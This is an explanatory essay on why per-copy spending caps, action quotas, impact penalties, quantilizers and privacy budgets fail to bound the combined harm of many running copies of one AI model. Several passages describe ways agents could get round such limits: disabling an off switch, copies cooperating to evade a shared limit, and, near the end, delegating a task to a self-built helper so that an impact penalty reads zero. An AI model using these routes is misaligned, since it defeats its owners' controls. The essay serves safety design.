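# Limits on total harm when one AI model runs as many copies

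## Copies, fleets and the limits placed on them

An AI model consists mainly of a large file of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds the file can run many copies of the model at once. Companies increasingly run models as agents, connected to tools that let them place orders, send messages or change files. An agent's owner usually sets limits to keep it from doing much damage, such as a daily spending cap, a quota of actions or a penalty for side effects. Most of these limits apply to each running agent separately, so they may allow far more total damage than the owner had in mind.

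Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each of which takes requests from staff, looks for suppliers and pays them. The company caps each copy's spending at $100 a day and will accept a total loss of $10,000 a day. Together, the caps allow $100,000 of spending a day, ten times the acceptable loss. If 100 copies each spent their full $100 on worthless goods, the company's losses would reach the $10,000 limit without the caps blocking any payments.

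Most of the company's spending buys something useful, and on an ordinary day it may lose nothing. The caps matter when a fraudulent supplier has found a way to attract orders from many copies, or when someone has put a mistake into the instructions that all the copies follow. In either case, the caps would not stop the losses at $10,000.

### What copies share and what they do not

A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own context and its own task. The context is the text the model works from at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned. A fleet is all the copies whose combined effect a limit has to bound, so which copies belong to it depends on the limit, not the hardware. If the company in the example also runs 50 copies of the same model to answer customers' emails, those 50 are outside the fleet for a limit on purchasing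 but inside it for a limit on how much confidential data the company's agents may disclose.

All copies of a model have the same weights. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a comment that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded one unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. The programmer Simon Willison reposted the comment on his weblog. Copies that do the same job usually share more than weights and software. The purchasing agents all start from the same standing instructions, use the same ordering tool and pay from the same company account. If 1,000 copies use one set of credentials (the passwords and keys that give software access to such an account), a supplier or a bank sees a single customer.

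Copies of a model don't have to share credentials, though. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for deciding what agents may do, points out that tasks sharing one model can have different identities with different permissions. The company could give every copy its own account number and still run them all from one file.

Each copy has its own context, task and memory. When one purchasing agent has spent $90, that fact appears in its context but not in those of the other 999. Some agents keep notes between tasks, but other copies can read those notes only if a builder has set up a shared store. Two copies may also act differently on the same request, because models normally choose their words partly at random.

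Owners often end up with limits on single copies because these limits are easier to check. To check a purchase against a copy's $100 cap, the software around that copy needs only the copy's receipts. To check the same purchase against a $10,000 total for all copies, the software also needs data on what every other copy has spent and is about to spend, and no copy holds that data.

Copies also create a different problem because they share the same habits. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic adds that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer. That passage is about users' intentions,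 but the same reasoning applies to purchasing. If the model tends to accept a certain kind of forged invoice, every copy has the same tendency, and a fraudster who discovers it in one can try it on the rest.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes. For example, a purchasing agent that always rounds an order up to the next full carton wastes very little, but a thousand such agents could order enough surplus to fill a warehouse.

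### How many copies run together

A fleet of 1,000 is realistic. The largest figure here comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, which presents a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. On the order of 10,000 agents, all powered by one internal model, ran at the same time to find the solution, and the effort took about 88 hours. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available during the effort. A fleet's weights can therefore change while it is working, and anyone who tested a limit on the old version may have to test it again.

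Two months later, Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The company's first such proof, published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction.

| Project (2026) | Copies running together | Duration |
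|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes problem | on the order of 10,000 | about 88 hours |
| OpenAI, Euler problem (no viscosity) | nearly 100 | about 50 hours |
| Anthropic, first Fermat proof | dozens | 11 days |
| Anthropic, second Fermat proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours |

The second Fermat project is a working example of how agents can share some things and keep others separate. Each agent had its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment without internet access), its own branch of the project's files and its own assigned work. The agents shared the model, the tools, a main file repository and a database in which they claimed tasks and left notes for one another. Everything that passed between a sandbox and the outside went through a gateway, the one point an action must pass through to take effect. Such a gateway is a natural place to enforce a limit on all copies together, because it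 is one of the few parts of the system that every copy has to use.

The same project also ran into a shared limit by accident. At first all the agents worked on a single machine, which ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. Martin reported that the staff had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs. They then gave each agent its own small virtual machine. This works for memory and disk space because a company can buy more of them, but not for the owner's $10,000, which stays the same however many copies there are.

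Both companies kept their agents isolated, and the work was mathematics, so these figures are evidence about the size of fleets and not about harm. They do show how quickly a cap on each copy can become ineffective as a fleet grows. If the fleet in the example grew from 1,000 copies to 10,000, the same $100 cap would allow a total of $1 million a day instead of $100,000.

### Resource budgets, caps on actions and impact penalties

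A per-copy limit is one that software checks against a single copy's actions only. A fleet limit applies to the combined actions or effects of all copies. Either can be a resource budget, a cap on actions or an impact penalty.

A resource budget limits how much of a resource, such as money, computing time or electricity, an agent may use. The $100 a day in the running example is one. Several recent security tools include budgets. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang cover, ToolFence checks whether an agent's tool calls stay within assigned budgets, and Bounded Agents tracks budgets together with the history of a session. Money is convenient to limit because every payment has an amount, but that amount can be a poor guide to the harm. A copy could spend $5 on the wrong part for a machine and halt a production line.

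A cap on actions limits how many times an agent may do a certain kind of thing in a given period. The company might let each purchasing agent place five orders a day, whatever their price. Such caps suit actions that have no natural price, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but they treat all actions of one kind alike. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) raise the same objection to permissions in general, because a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail the agent will send. They would instead define an agent's authority by its effects, including what data it discloses and to whom, and how much money it spends. This is closer to what an owner cares about, but it depends on someone correctly describing what each tool can do.

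An impact penalty is a term in an agent's objective, the score it acts to raise, that subtracts for changes to the world beyond its task. For example, a purchasing agent might gain points for obtaining 200 desks and lose points if its orders leave every other buyer in town without desks. To measure such changes, the designer needs a baseline world to compare with. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) chose the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. They had very powerful systems in mind. Even a goal such as filtering spam could go badly wrong with such a system, since shutting down the whole internet would also stop the spam. They hoped a general penalty for large changes would make it unnecessary to list every possible harm in advance.

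An impact penalty also differs from the other two in that it works through the agent's own choices, whereas a gateway can refuse a payment that would break a budget, whatever the agent chooses. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates the penalty from its own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the penalty will be wrong too, with no outside check to correct it.

### Two agents, two purchases

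Per-copy limits can fail to limit the total even with two agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both do, so the user ends up with two items. An auditor checking either purchasing agent's records would find that it had stayed within its limit. Wei and Xiong use the same case and conclude that "per-agent limits do not compose into task limits".

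In this case the user stated the right total, but it was lost when the first agent passed its full permission to each of two others. In the running example, the company with 1,000 purchasing agents never gave its software a total. It wrote down a figure for one copy, so the total grew with the number of copies. A builder has to guard against both mistakes, and the first could grow as large as the second. If a lead agent in a team arranged like the one in the Fermat project had passed a one-item permission to each of 999 helpers, it would have authorized 999 purchases.

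Both papers trace the problem to the way security software commonly checks whether an agent holds a valid credential for the action it requests. Zhou and Zhang observe that a credential can still be valid after another agent has spent the full amount the user authorized for the task. Whether a purchase is still permissible depends on what the other agents have done, so the software needs a record that covers all of them and must reserve an item for one agent before the purchase begins.

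The two-purchases case is an illustration, and neither paper presents it as an experiment. Its result follows from counting, so it hardly needs testing. The example gives no evidence of how often fleets in actual use exceed what their owners intended. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that they specify their model but have not yet measured how it works in deployment.

Impact penalties have the same gap, which researchers noticed early. Armstrong and Levinstein, listing the known problems of their approach, warned that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if no single one did. Suppose each of the 1,000 purchasing agents buys one box of a scarce medicine. Compared with a world in which any one copy never ran, the difference is one box, so each copy's penalty is close to zero. Together, though, the copies may empty the region's pharmacies. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested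 a remedy, which they called a patch for a particular issue.

### The work of setting a fleet limit

The company in the example must first decide whether to limit spending, the number of orders or some estimate of harm. It faces this choice because the owner cares about losses, but a gateway has only the price at the moment of purchase. The company must then set the limit by working back from the $10,000, allowing for the chance that one error affects many copies on the same day.

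To enforce the budget, the company needs a ledger of what it has granted, reserved and spent. The ledger has to stay correct when two copies request the last $50 at the same moment, or when a machine crashes halfway through a payment. The company must also count the copies, and it needs a rule for helpers that a copy starts on its own and for copies that another department runs from the same account. Since copies can exchange messages, it has to plan for them to cooperate, including to get around the limit. Finally, it has to test these controls by trying to break them, and find out how much the fleet can still spend after someone orders a stop and before the last copy stops.

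## Working out the total that a per-copy limit allows

When a per-copy limit applies to money, the total it allows is the limit multiplied by the number of copies. For other kinds of harm, the result of that multiplication can be far too high or far too low, so a builder has to know how the harm from one copy combines with the harm from the rest.

### Four ways for harm to combine

Harm is additive when the total is the sum of the harm each copy causes. For example, if two copies each waste $100, the company loses $200. With N copies and a cap of C on each, the total is at most N × C, or $100,000 in the running example.

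Threshold harm is negligible until the total reaches a certain level. Suppose the company's mail provider suspends its account once it has sent 5,000 messages in a day, and each of the 1,000 purchasing agents may send ten. If 499 copies use up their quotas, the account has sent 4,990 messages and nothing happens. When the 500th copy sends its tenth message, the whole company loses its email. A trial with 50 copies would not have revealed the problem, because they could have sent at most 500 messages. To set the limit, the builder subtracts other use of the account from the threshold and divides what remains among the copies. If staff and other software send 2,000 messages a day, the copies can send at most 2,999 without triggering the suspension, which is only two each if every copy gets the same quota.

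Interacting harm arises only from combinations of actions. Suppose one copy tells a courier which evening a warehouse will receive a load of laptops, and another gives a contractor the code to the warehouse door. Each message is routine, but a thief who obtained both could empty the building. Multiplying one copy's harm by the number of copies gives a total of zero, because neither message does any harm on its own. There are also many combinations to consider, since 1,000 copies form 499,500 pairs. The limit has to name the dangerous combination. For example, the gateway could refuse to release the door code once any copy has released the delivery date, and refuse to release the date once any copy has released the code.

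Saturating harm stops growing at some point. If one copy publishes the company's confidential price list, a second copy publishing it does little further damage. Per-copy limits may be enough for this kind of harm if all the copies have access to the same material. Suppose the company has 50,000 customer records and lets each copy disclose 50. If every copy can see only the same 50 records, the fleet can't disclose more than 50, but if each copy can see a different 50, the fleet can disclose all 50,000. In the second case, the harm stops growing only when every record has been disclosed.

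One email can contribute to several of these harms, since it may count toward the provider's line and reveal a delivery date. The builder should therefore classify harms rather than types of action, and work out a limit for each harm. When the class is unclear, treating the harm as additive is safe only if the other possibility is that it saturates. If the harm might be interacting, adding up the copies' separate harms could give a total far below the real one.

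### Splitting a budget or sharing it

For additive harm, an obvious remedy is to divide the acceptable total by the number of copies. In the running example, dividing $10,000 among 1,000 copies caps each at $10 a day. The fleet then can't lose more than $10,000 a day, and the copies don't need to know anything about one another.

But suppose an order costs $60. No copy can afford one, so the fleet buys nothing all day. A shared pool of $10,000 would have the same maximum loss but would let the copies place 166 orders, for a total of $9,960.

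Dividing by N therefore gives a correct limit but can make the budget useless. The problem is worst when a purchase costs more than a share, but smaller purchases can also leave money unspent. At $6 an order, each copy could buy once and would have $4 left that no other copy could use, so the shares would fund 1,000 orders, while a pool would fund 1,666. Uneven demand has a similar effect, since 850 shares go unused on a day when only 150 copies have anything to buy.

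The company could instead hand out 166 shares of $60, each reserved for one copy. That funds as many orders as the pool does, but someone has to decide in advance which 166 copies will need the money. Any division also depends on N staying fixed, since each new copy with its own $10 cap raises the maximum total. A pool avoids both problems, but it needs a ledger that stays correct when many copies spend at once.

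### Caps that reset

The total also depends on how often the cap resets. Suppose the software applies the $100 cap to each session, and each copy goes through 20 sessions a day. Each copy can then spend $2,000 a day, and the fleet can spend $2 million, 200 times the acceptable loss. A new session starts whenever a copy restarts, which happens for ordinary reasons such as a crash, a full context or a new task. Replacing copies has the same effect. If a new copy replaces each one every hour, 24,000 copies will run in a day, each with its own cap, even though no more than 1,000 run at once.

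A cap on each order is weaker still, because it puts no ceiling on a day's spending unless something else limits the number of orders. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), separates rules that check a single transaction, such as this cap, from rules that depend on history, such as rate limits and cumulative spending bounds.

| What the $100 limit applies to | Most that 1,000 copies can spend in a day |
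|---|---|
| Each copy, per day | $100,000 |
| Each order, with five orders per copy per day | $500,000 |
| Each session, with 20 sessions per copy per day | $2 million |
| Each order, with any number of orders | no maximum |

A daily cap that resets at midnight can allow twice the capped amount within a few minutes. A copy can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after, so a fleet of 1,000 copies could spend $200,000. If the company wants to limit losses in any 24-hour period, its software should add up spending over the previous 24 hours at each purchase instead of resetting the total at midnight.

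Resetting a limit makes sense when whatever it protects has recovered. The company can bear a $10,000 loss every day, so it makes sense to reset the fleet's budget daily. Restarting a copy doesn't restore any of the company's money, so there is no reason to reset the copy's allowance.

### Quantilizers

Some limits restrict how an agent chooses instead of what it spends. One of them, the quantilizer, has a mathematical guarantee for a single copy, so we can calculate what happens to that guarantee when there are many. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. Such an agent will cause harm that its designers forgot to include in the score if doing so raises the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work.

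A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the orders that experienced human buyers place, weighted by how often they place them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks at random from those. With q = 0.1, a purchasing agent would pick at random from the highest-scoring tenth of human buyers' orders.

The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer picks actions. A trusted buyer takes action a with probability D(a), and the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a). The kept actions have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1 again. Q(a) is therefore D(a)/q for a kept action and zero for a discarded one, so it never exceeds D(a)/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this bound as a lemma, including for an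 action that falls exactly on the cutoff.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which can be unknown but must not be negative. The expected harm from the quantilizer is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, that sum is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a) × c(a), which is the expected harm from the trusted buyer. The expected harm from a quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the trusted buyer when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

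When the costs of N copies are additive, their expected total cost is the sum of their expected costs, whether or not the copies choose independently. This total is at most N/q times the expected cost of one trusted buyer. That equals 1/q times the expected cost of N trusted buyers, the same factor that applies when one copy is compared with one trusted buyer.

The bound is much higher when the cost depends on the combination of actions the copies take. If the copies choose independently, the probability of a particular combination is the product of their separate probabilities. Each of the N probabilities can be up to 1/q times the trusted figure, so the product, and therefore the expected cost, can be up to (1/q)^N times the trusted figure. For three copies with q = 0.1, the expected cost can be up to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times that of three trusted buyers.

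The following example reaches this bound. Suppose three copies each buy one of a hospital's three backup generators. One manufacturer's generators all have the same defect, and trusted buyers choose that manufacturer one time in ten. The hospital loses power, at a cost of $1 million, only if all three generators are defective. With three trusted buyers choosing independently, that happens one time in 1,000, for an expected cost of $1,000. But suppose the defective generators are also the cheapest, and cheaper orders score higher. The top-scoring tenth of orders then consists entirely of defective generators, so all three quantilizers buy them, and the expected cost is $1 million. If each defective generator instead needed only a $200 repair, the cost would be additive. One trusted buyer would cost the hospital $20 on average and the three quantilizers $600, which is N/q, or 30, times as much.

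The exponent is the number of copies whose actions have to combine, which may be much smaller than the number of copies in the fleet. If all the harm comes from pairs of copies, the factor at q = 0.1 is 100 even with 1,000 copies. The trusted buyers' own cost also rises with the number of pairs, however. All these joint bounds assume that the copies choose independently, so a fault shared by all the copies can make the outcome worse.

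A builder could try to restore the single-copy guarantee by making each copy more cautious. To keep the joint factor at 10 with three copies, each would have to sample from about the top 46% of trusted actions. With 1,000 copies, each would have to sample from the top 99.77%, so it would act almost exactly like the trusted buyer. Each copy's share of the limit would be too small to be useful, like the $10 share that can't pay for a $60 order. As with the pool, it is better to treat the fleet as a whole. A central planner could take complete plans that trusted buyers might have produced for all 1,000 copies and sample from the best tenth. The factor would then be 10 for any cost that is never negative, including joint costs. But the planner would have to compare plans for the entire fleet, and the copies could no longer decide for themselves.

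The same arithmetic applies to one copy that makes many decisions in a row. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it generalizes a version that assumes the harms from separate decisions are independent. That assumption fails in cases like the generators.

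A real agent may also not keep closely to the 1/q bound. Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball) and ranked the recordings by a deliberately flawed score. In all three games, the quantilizers did better by the true score than agents trained to maximize the flawed one. But simply imitating the recordings did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, and quantilizing gave a substantial gain only for the hopping robot. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, because it learns from samples of the trusted distribution. Small errors of this kind compound across copies. If the true factor for one copy were 12 instead of 10, the joint factor for three copies would be 1,728 instead of 1,000.

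### Privacy loss and the budget for a dataset

Data privacy researchers have worked on many-user budgets for years, and their results apply quite directly to fleets. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that the answers depend very little on any one person's record. A query has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the factor is about 1.01, so someone who sees the answer learns almost nothing about whether a given person is in the data. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

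The basic composition rule is that privacy losses add up. If someone runs queries with losses ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to εₖ on the same data, the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. The derivation is close to the one for quantilizers. When each query uses fresh noise, the probability of a whole series of answers is a product, and each factor can change by at most its own e^ε. Multiplying the factors adds the exponents. (A quantilizer's factor of 1/q plays the same role as e^ε, although it limits the change in one direction only.)

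Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent may each query a medical database with a privacy budget of 0.01. The answers one copy receives are practically harmless, but the answers to all the copies could have a total privacy loss of 10, which leaves patients with hardly any protection from someone who collects them. Every answer adds to a patient's exposure, whichever copy asked the question, so the budget has to cover the whole dataset, not each copy separately.

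*DProvDB* (2023), a system for databases with several analysts, limits both the privacy loss to each analyst and the total. Its analysts have a legal duty not to share their results, and the limit on the total applies even if they do. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which manages privacy budgets in web browsers, includes a proof that the budgets of colluding parties add together even when they run their queries at the same time. The sum doubles if the parties also use each other's public data.

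Separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a draft web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases. Each user's browser kept a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. The team proved that one advertiser's results could reveal more than its budget allowed, and that the excess could grow in proportion to the number of other advertisers. This can happen because earlier results affect later data. For example, a shoe seller and a hat seller might use past measurements to decide how much to bid for an ad space on a news site. The bids determine which ad a user sees, so the record of that ad reflects what both sellers had learned. The draft standard has since adopted the team's method for enforcing one budget across all advertisers.

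Adding up per-account limits can overstate the total privacy loss. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies services that search a customer's documents and add noise before choosing which ones to pass to a language model. If k accounts pool what they learn, their joint privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of k. For ten accounts with a privacy budget of 1 each, the loss is about 3.16, compared with 10 by simple addition, and for fifty it is about 7.07. Burnat's bound also includes a smaller term proportional to k, which raises the guaranteed maximums to about 3.9 and 10.7. The bound requires independent noise for each query, and the guarantee has a small chance of failing. Unlike privacy losses, financial losses don't partly cancel out, so a builder shouldn't apply the square root to a spending cap.

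Privacy loss can even stop growing as more analysts pool their results. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) describes a design in which any group of analysts who do so learns no more than the largest single budget in the group allows. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) pursues a similar goal without making any of the answers less accurate. One way to do this is to produce the less precise answer by adding more noise to the more precise one, so that it contains nothing new. In the customer records example, the total likewise stays at 50 if every copy can see only the same 50 records.

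A few of the parties sharing a budget can use it all up, which can't happen with separate budgets. In an example from Tholoniat and colleagues, the budget for all advertisers is 4 and each may use 0.5, so an attacker with eight websites could exhaust it after one visit from the user. Likewise, 100 copies that each spend $100 would empty the company's pool and leave the other 900 with nothing. The team's remedy is to tie spending to what the user does, partly by capping how many new sites can draw on the budget after a single click. The company could similarly require a separate staff request for each order. The team also kept the separate budgets, now to stop any one advertiser from taking too much rather than to guarantee privacy. The company has the same reason to keep its $100 caps, since without them a single faulty copy could spend the entire $10,000.

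## Writing an impact penalty for all copies together

A spending pool can't limit harm that has no price or that the owner hasn't thought of. An impact penalty could cover both kinds, but researchers wrote the usual formulas for a single agent.

### Penalties for a single agent

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the size of the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts compared with the task. In this proposal, u should have a maximum that the AI can approach fairly easily, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any penalty.

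The AI calculates R by comparing a forecast of the world given that someone switched it on (X) with a forecast for the baseline, in which nobody ever did (¬X). The designers could make ¬X a real possibility by sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

No two possible worlds match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of measurements, perhaps billions of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of readings, one of their measures of impact is

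R = the maximum over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI looks for the set of readings whose probability changes most depending on whether the AI was on, and R is the size of that change. Suppose one set has a probability of 3% with the AI off and 8% with it on, and no other set differs by more. Then R is 0.05, and with μ = 10 the penalty is 0.5, which is half the maximum task score if scores run from 0 to 1.

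Choosing μ is difficult. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect, and that the next one might skip the safe range and cause dangerous behavior.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes across all the goals:

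Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and subtracts the result from its task reward, r:

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 20 and 10 to an agent that does nothing now, and an action changes these values to 10, 16 and 12. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 and the scale is 40, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.1 of reward. The penalty counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 4. If only losses counted, the agent could disable its off switch without a penalty, because an agent that nobody can switch off is better able to pursue almost any goal.

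Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent on its way to a goal could push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five discouraged side effects that nobody had described to the agent. A simpler version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later.

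Turner and colleagues also compared three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it is the world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the robot. They therefore preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call stepwise inaction. All three baselines were designed for one agent, but in a fleet, the other copies keep working when one does nothing.

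### 150 copies and one aquifer

Suppose 150 copies each control the irrigation pump on a different farm, and all the farms draw on the same aquifer. The aquifer can supply 100 units of water a day. If the farms take more, seawater flows in and does $300,000 of damage. On a dry day, every copy pumps one unit.

Each copy compares this outcome with the world in which nobody switched that copy on. In that world the other 149 copies pump 149 units and the seawater still flows in, so each of the 150 copies has an impact of zero.

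If exactly 101 copies pump, the charges overstate the harm instead. If any one of them had not pumped, the farms would have taken only 100 units, so each copy is charged the full $300,000 and the charges total $30.3 million. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, describes the same problem with benefits. If four organizations are all necessary for a benefit of x, each has an impact of x when considered individually, but their combined impact is also x, not 4x.

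| Copies that pump | Actual damage | Total of the charges, each against "this copy off" | Fleet's charge against "all copies off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 101 | $300,000 | $30.3 million | $300,000 |
| 150 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

The baseline "all copies off" gives the right total in every row. A builder could get this baseline within Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme by using one start signal for the whole fleet, so that ¬X means no copy ever ran.

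The joint baseline measures the fleet's impact correctly, but it affects the copies' behavior only when something chooses for all of them at once. A copy that chooses alone and expects the other 149 to pump has no reason to hold back, because the fleet's penalty will be $300,000 whether or not it joins them. A central planner could choose for all the copies, and so could training, because a change to the shared weights changes every copy.

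Training the copies to pump less often would make them less likely to exceed the 100-unit limit, but would leave more of it unused. If each copy independently pumps with a probability of 60%, the fleet takes an average of 90 units a day and exceeds 100 on about 4% of days. At 55%, it exceeds 100 on well under 1% of days, but an average of 17 or 18 safe units go unused. A shared ledger that allocates exactly 100 units would avoid both problems.

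Another option is to divide the joint damage among the copies using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each copy pays for the damage it adds when it starts, averaged over every order in which the copies could start one at a time. Here the 101st copy to start always adds the whole $300,000. Each copy comes 101st in 1/150 of the orders, so each pays $2,000. The charges add up to the total damage. A copy that doesn't pump pays nothing, so each copy has a reason to stop even if it expects the others to continue.

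That reason may be too weak or too strong. If a unit of water is worth $2,500 to a farm, all 150 copies will pump and pay the $2,000. The farms then gain $375,000 and lose $300,000, for a net gain of $75,000. If only 100 copies had pumped, the farms would have gained $250,000. If a unit is worth only $1,500, all 150 copies may decide to stop at the same moment, and nobody uses the 100 units that were safe to take. The copies still need a way to agree on which of them will pump, because the Shapley value only determines who pays for the damage.

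The penalty for all copies together is also easy to calculate here only because the copies are interchangeable. For 150 copies that do different things, an exact calculation could involve the damage from each of about 10^45 possible groups of copies.

Separate penalties would work if the copies took turns and had access to the running total. The copy about to take the 101st unit would predict that its own action would cause $300,000 of damage, so it would stop, as would every copy after it. But if 99 units have been taken and two copies start their pumps without information about each other, each predicts a total of 100 when the real total will be 101.

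### Alice, Bob and the laser

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to prevent AIs from having a large joint impact by making each one indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Elsewhere in their paper, they use the same idea to produce a large joint impact on purpose, so it is a doubtful remedy.

In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and someone has to aim a laser to deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. The designers instead build two AIs, Alice to work out the laser's x-coordinate and Bob to work out its y-coordinate. Alice's objective counts only worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds where Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser gets both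 coordinates and hits the asteroid. Either AI would still be penalized for anything that has a large impact without the other's help, such as escaping from its box.

The designers wanted this joint effect, but indifference would also permit an unwanted one. If each of 150 copies considers only worlds in which the other 149 are off, a copy that takes one unit from an aquifer that can spare 100 does no harm in those worlds. Its penalty is again zero, even though the copies together take 150 units. Indifference therefore does nothing about harm that the copies cause together by accident. It could still prevent some deliberate cooperation, because an AI gains nothing from a plan that works only when the others are on, but a penalty for doing harmful favors for other agents would address cooperation more directly.

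Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the laser scheme breaks down if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and see each other. Each robot would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and the researchers expect this to make its behavior undefined. Copies that leave notes for one another in a shared database would have much the same problem.

In "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting each AI learn a general concept of low impact from worlds where the other AI is off, then apply it when the other is on. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in every world the AI learned from, because the other AI is off in all of them. They know of no easy way to exclude such rules. They also point out that people stop patching an idea like this when they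 run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

### Escaping the penalty by building a second agent

Armstrong later showed that an agent can get around some impact penalties by building another agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot in a gridworld earns a reward for reaching a blue button. A red button stands for power that the designers don't want the robot to gain, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach it. The robot can also assemble a second robot from three parts nearby.

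Suppose the penalty uses the stepwise baseline. The first robot programs the second to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever it likes. Building the second robot incurs no penalty, because the first could still reach the red button as quickly as before. If the first robot then stays still for good, its penalty is zero on every later turn, whatever the second robot does, because the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing. According to a companion post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a second agent defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline, including one based on billions of measurements of the world.

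The trick is harder if the baseline is the world in which the first robot never acted. In Armstrong's map, the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot would have to take a longer route to avoid a penalty. The second robot can take the short route, because only the first robot's distance from the red button matters. But the first robot has to give up the power to order the second onto the red button, because that power would count as its own ability to get there. The second robot can go as near the red button as it likes, but it can't press it on the way.

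Penalties for losing abilities are more robust. If the first robot has to give its only legs to the second, it is penalized for no longer being able to reach the red button, unless the second robot still obeys its orders. One such penalty is relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making parts of the world harder to reach. Measures of the world's state are also robust, because they count a change whichever robot caused it.

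| Baseline | What the penalty measures | Can a second agent defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing at this step | Anything | Yes |
| Never having acted | Abilities the agent gains | Largely |
| Never having acted | Abilities the agent loses | No |
| Never having acted | The state of the world, whoever changed it | No |

The evidence is toy examples and some supporting mathematics. With many auxiliary goals, a second agent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong expects a capable AI to manage this, since a human found ways to do it in simple cases.

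If a copy in a fleet can start a helper, it can give the helper its task and then do nothing, as the first robot does, without having to assemble anything. A penalty would count what the helper does if it compared the world with one in which no copy ever ran, the same "all copies off" baseline that gave the right total for the aquifer.

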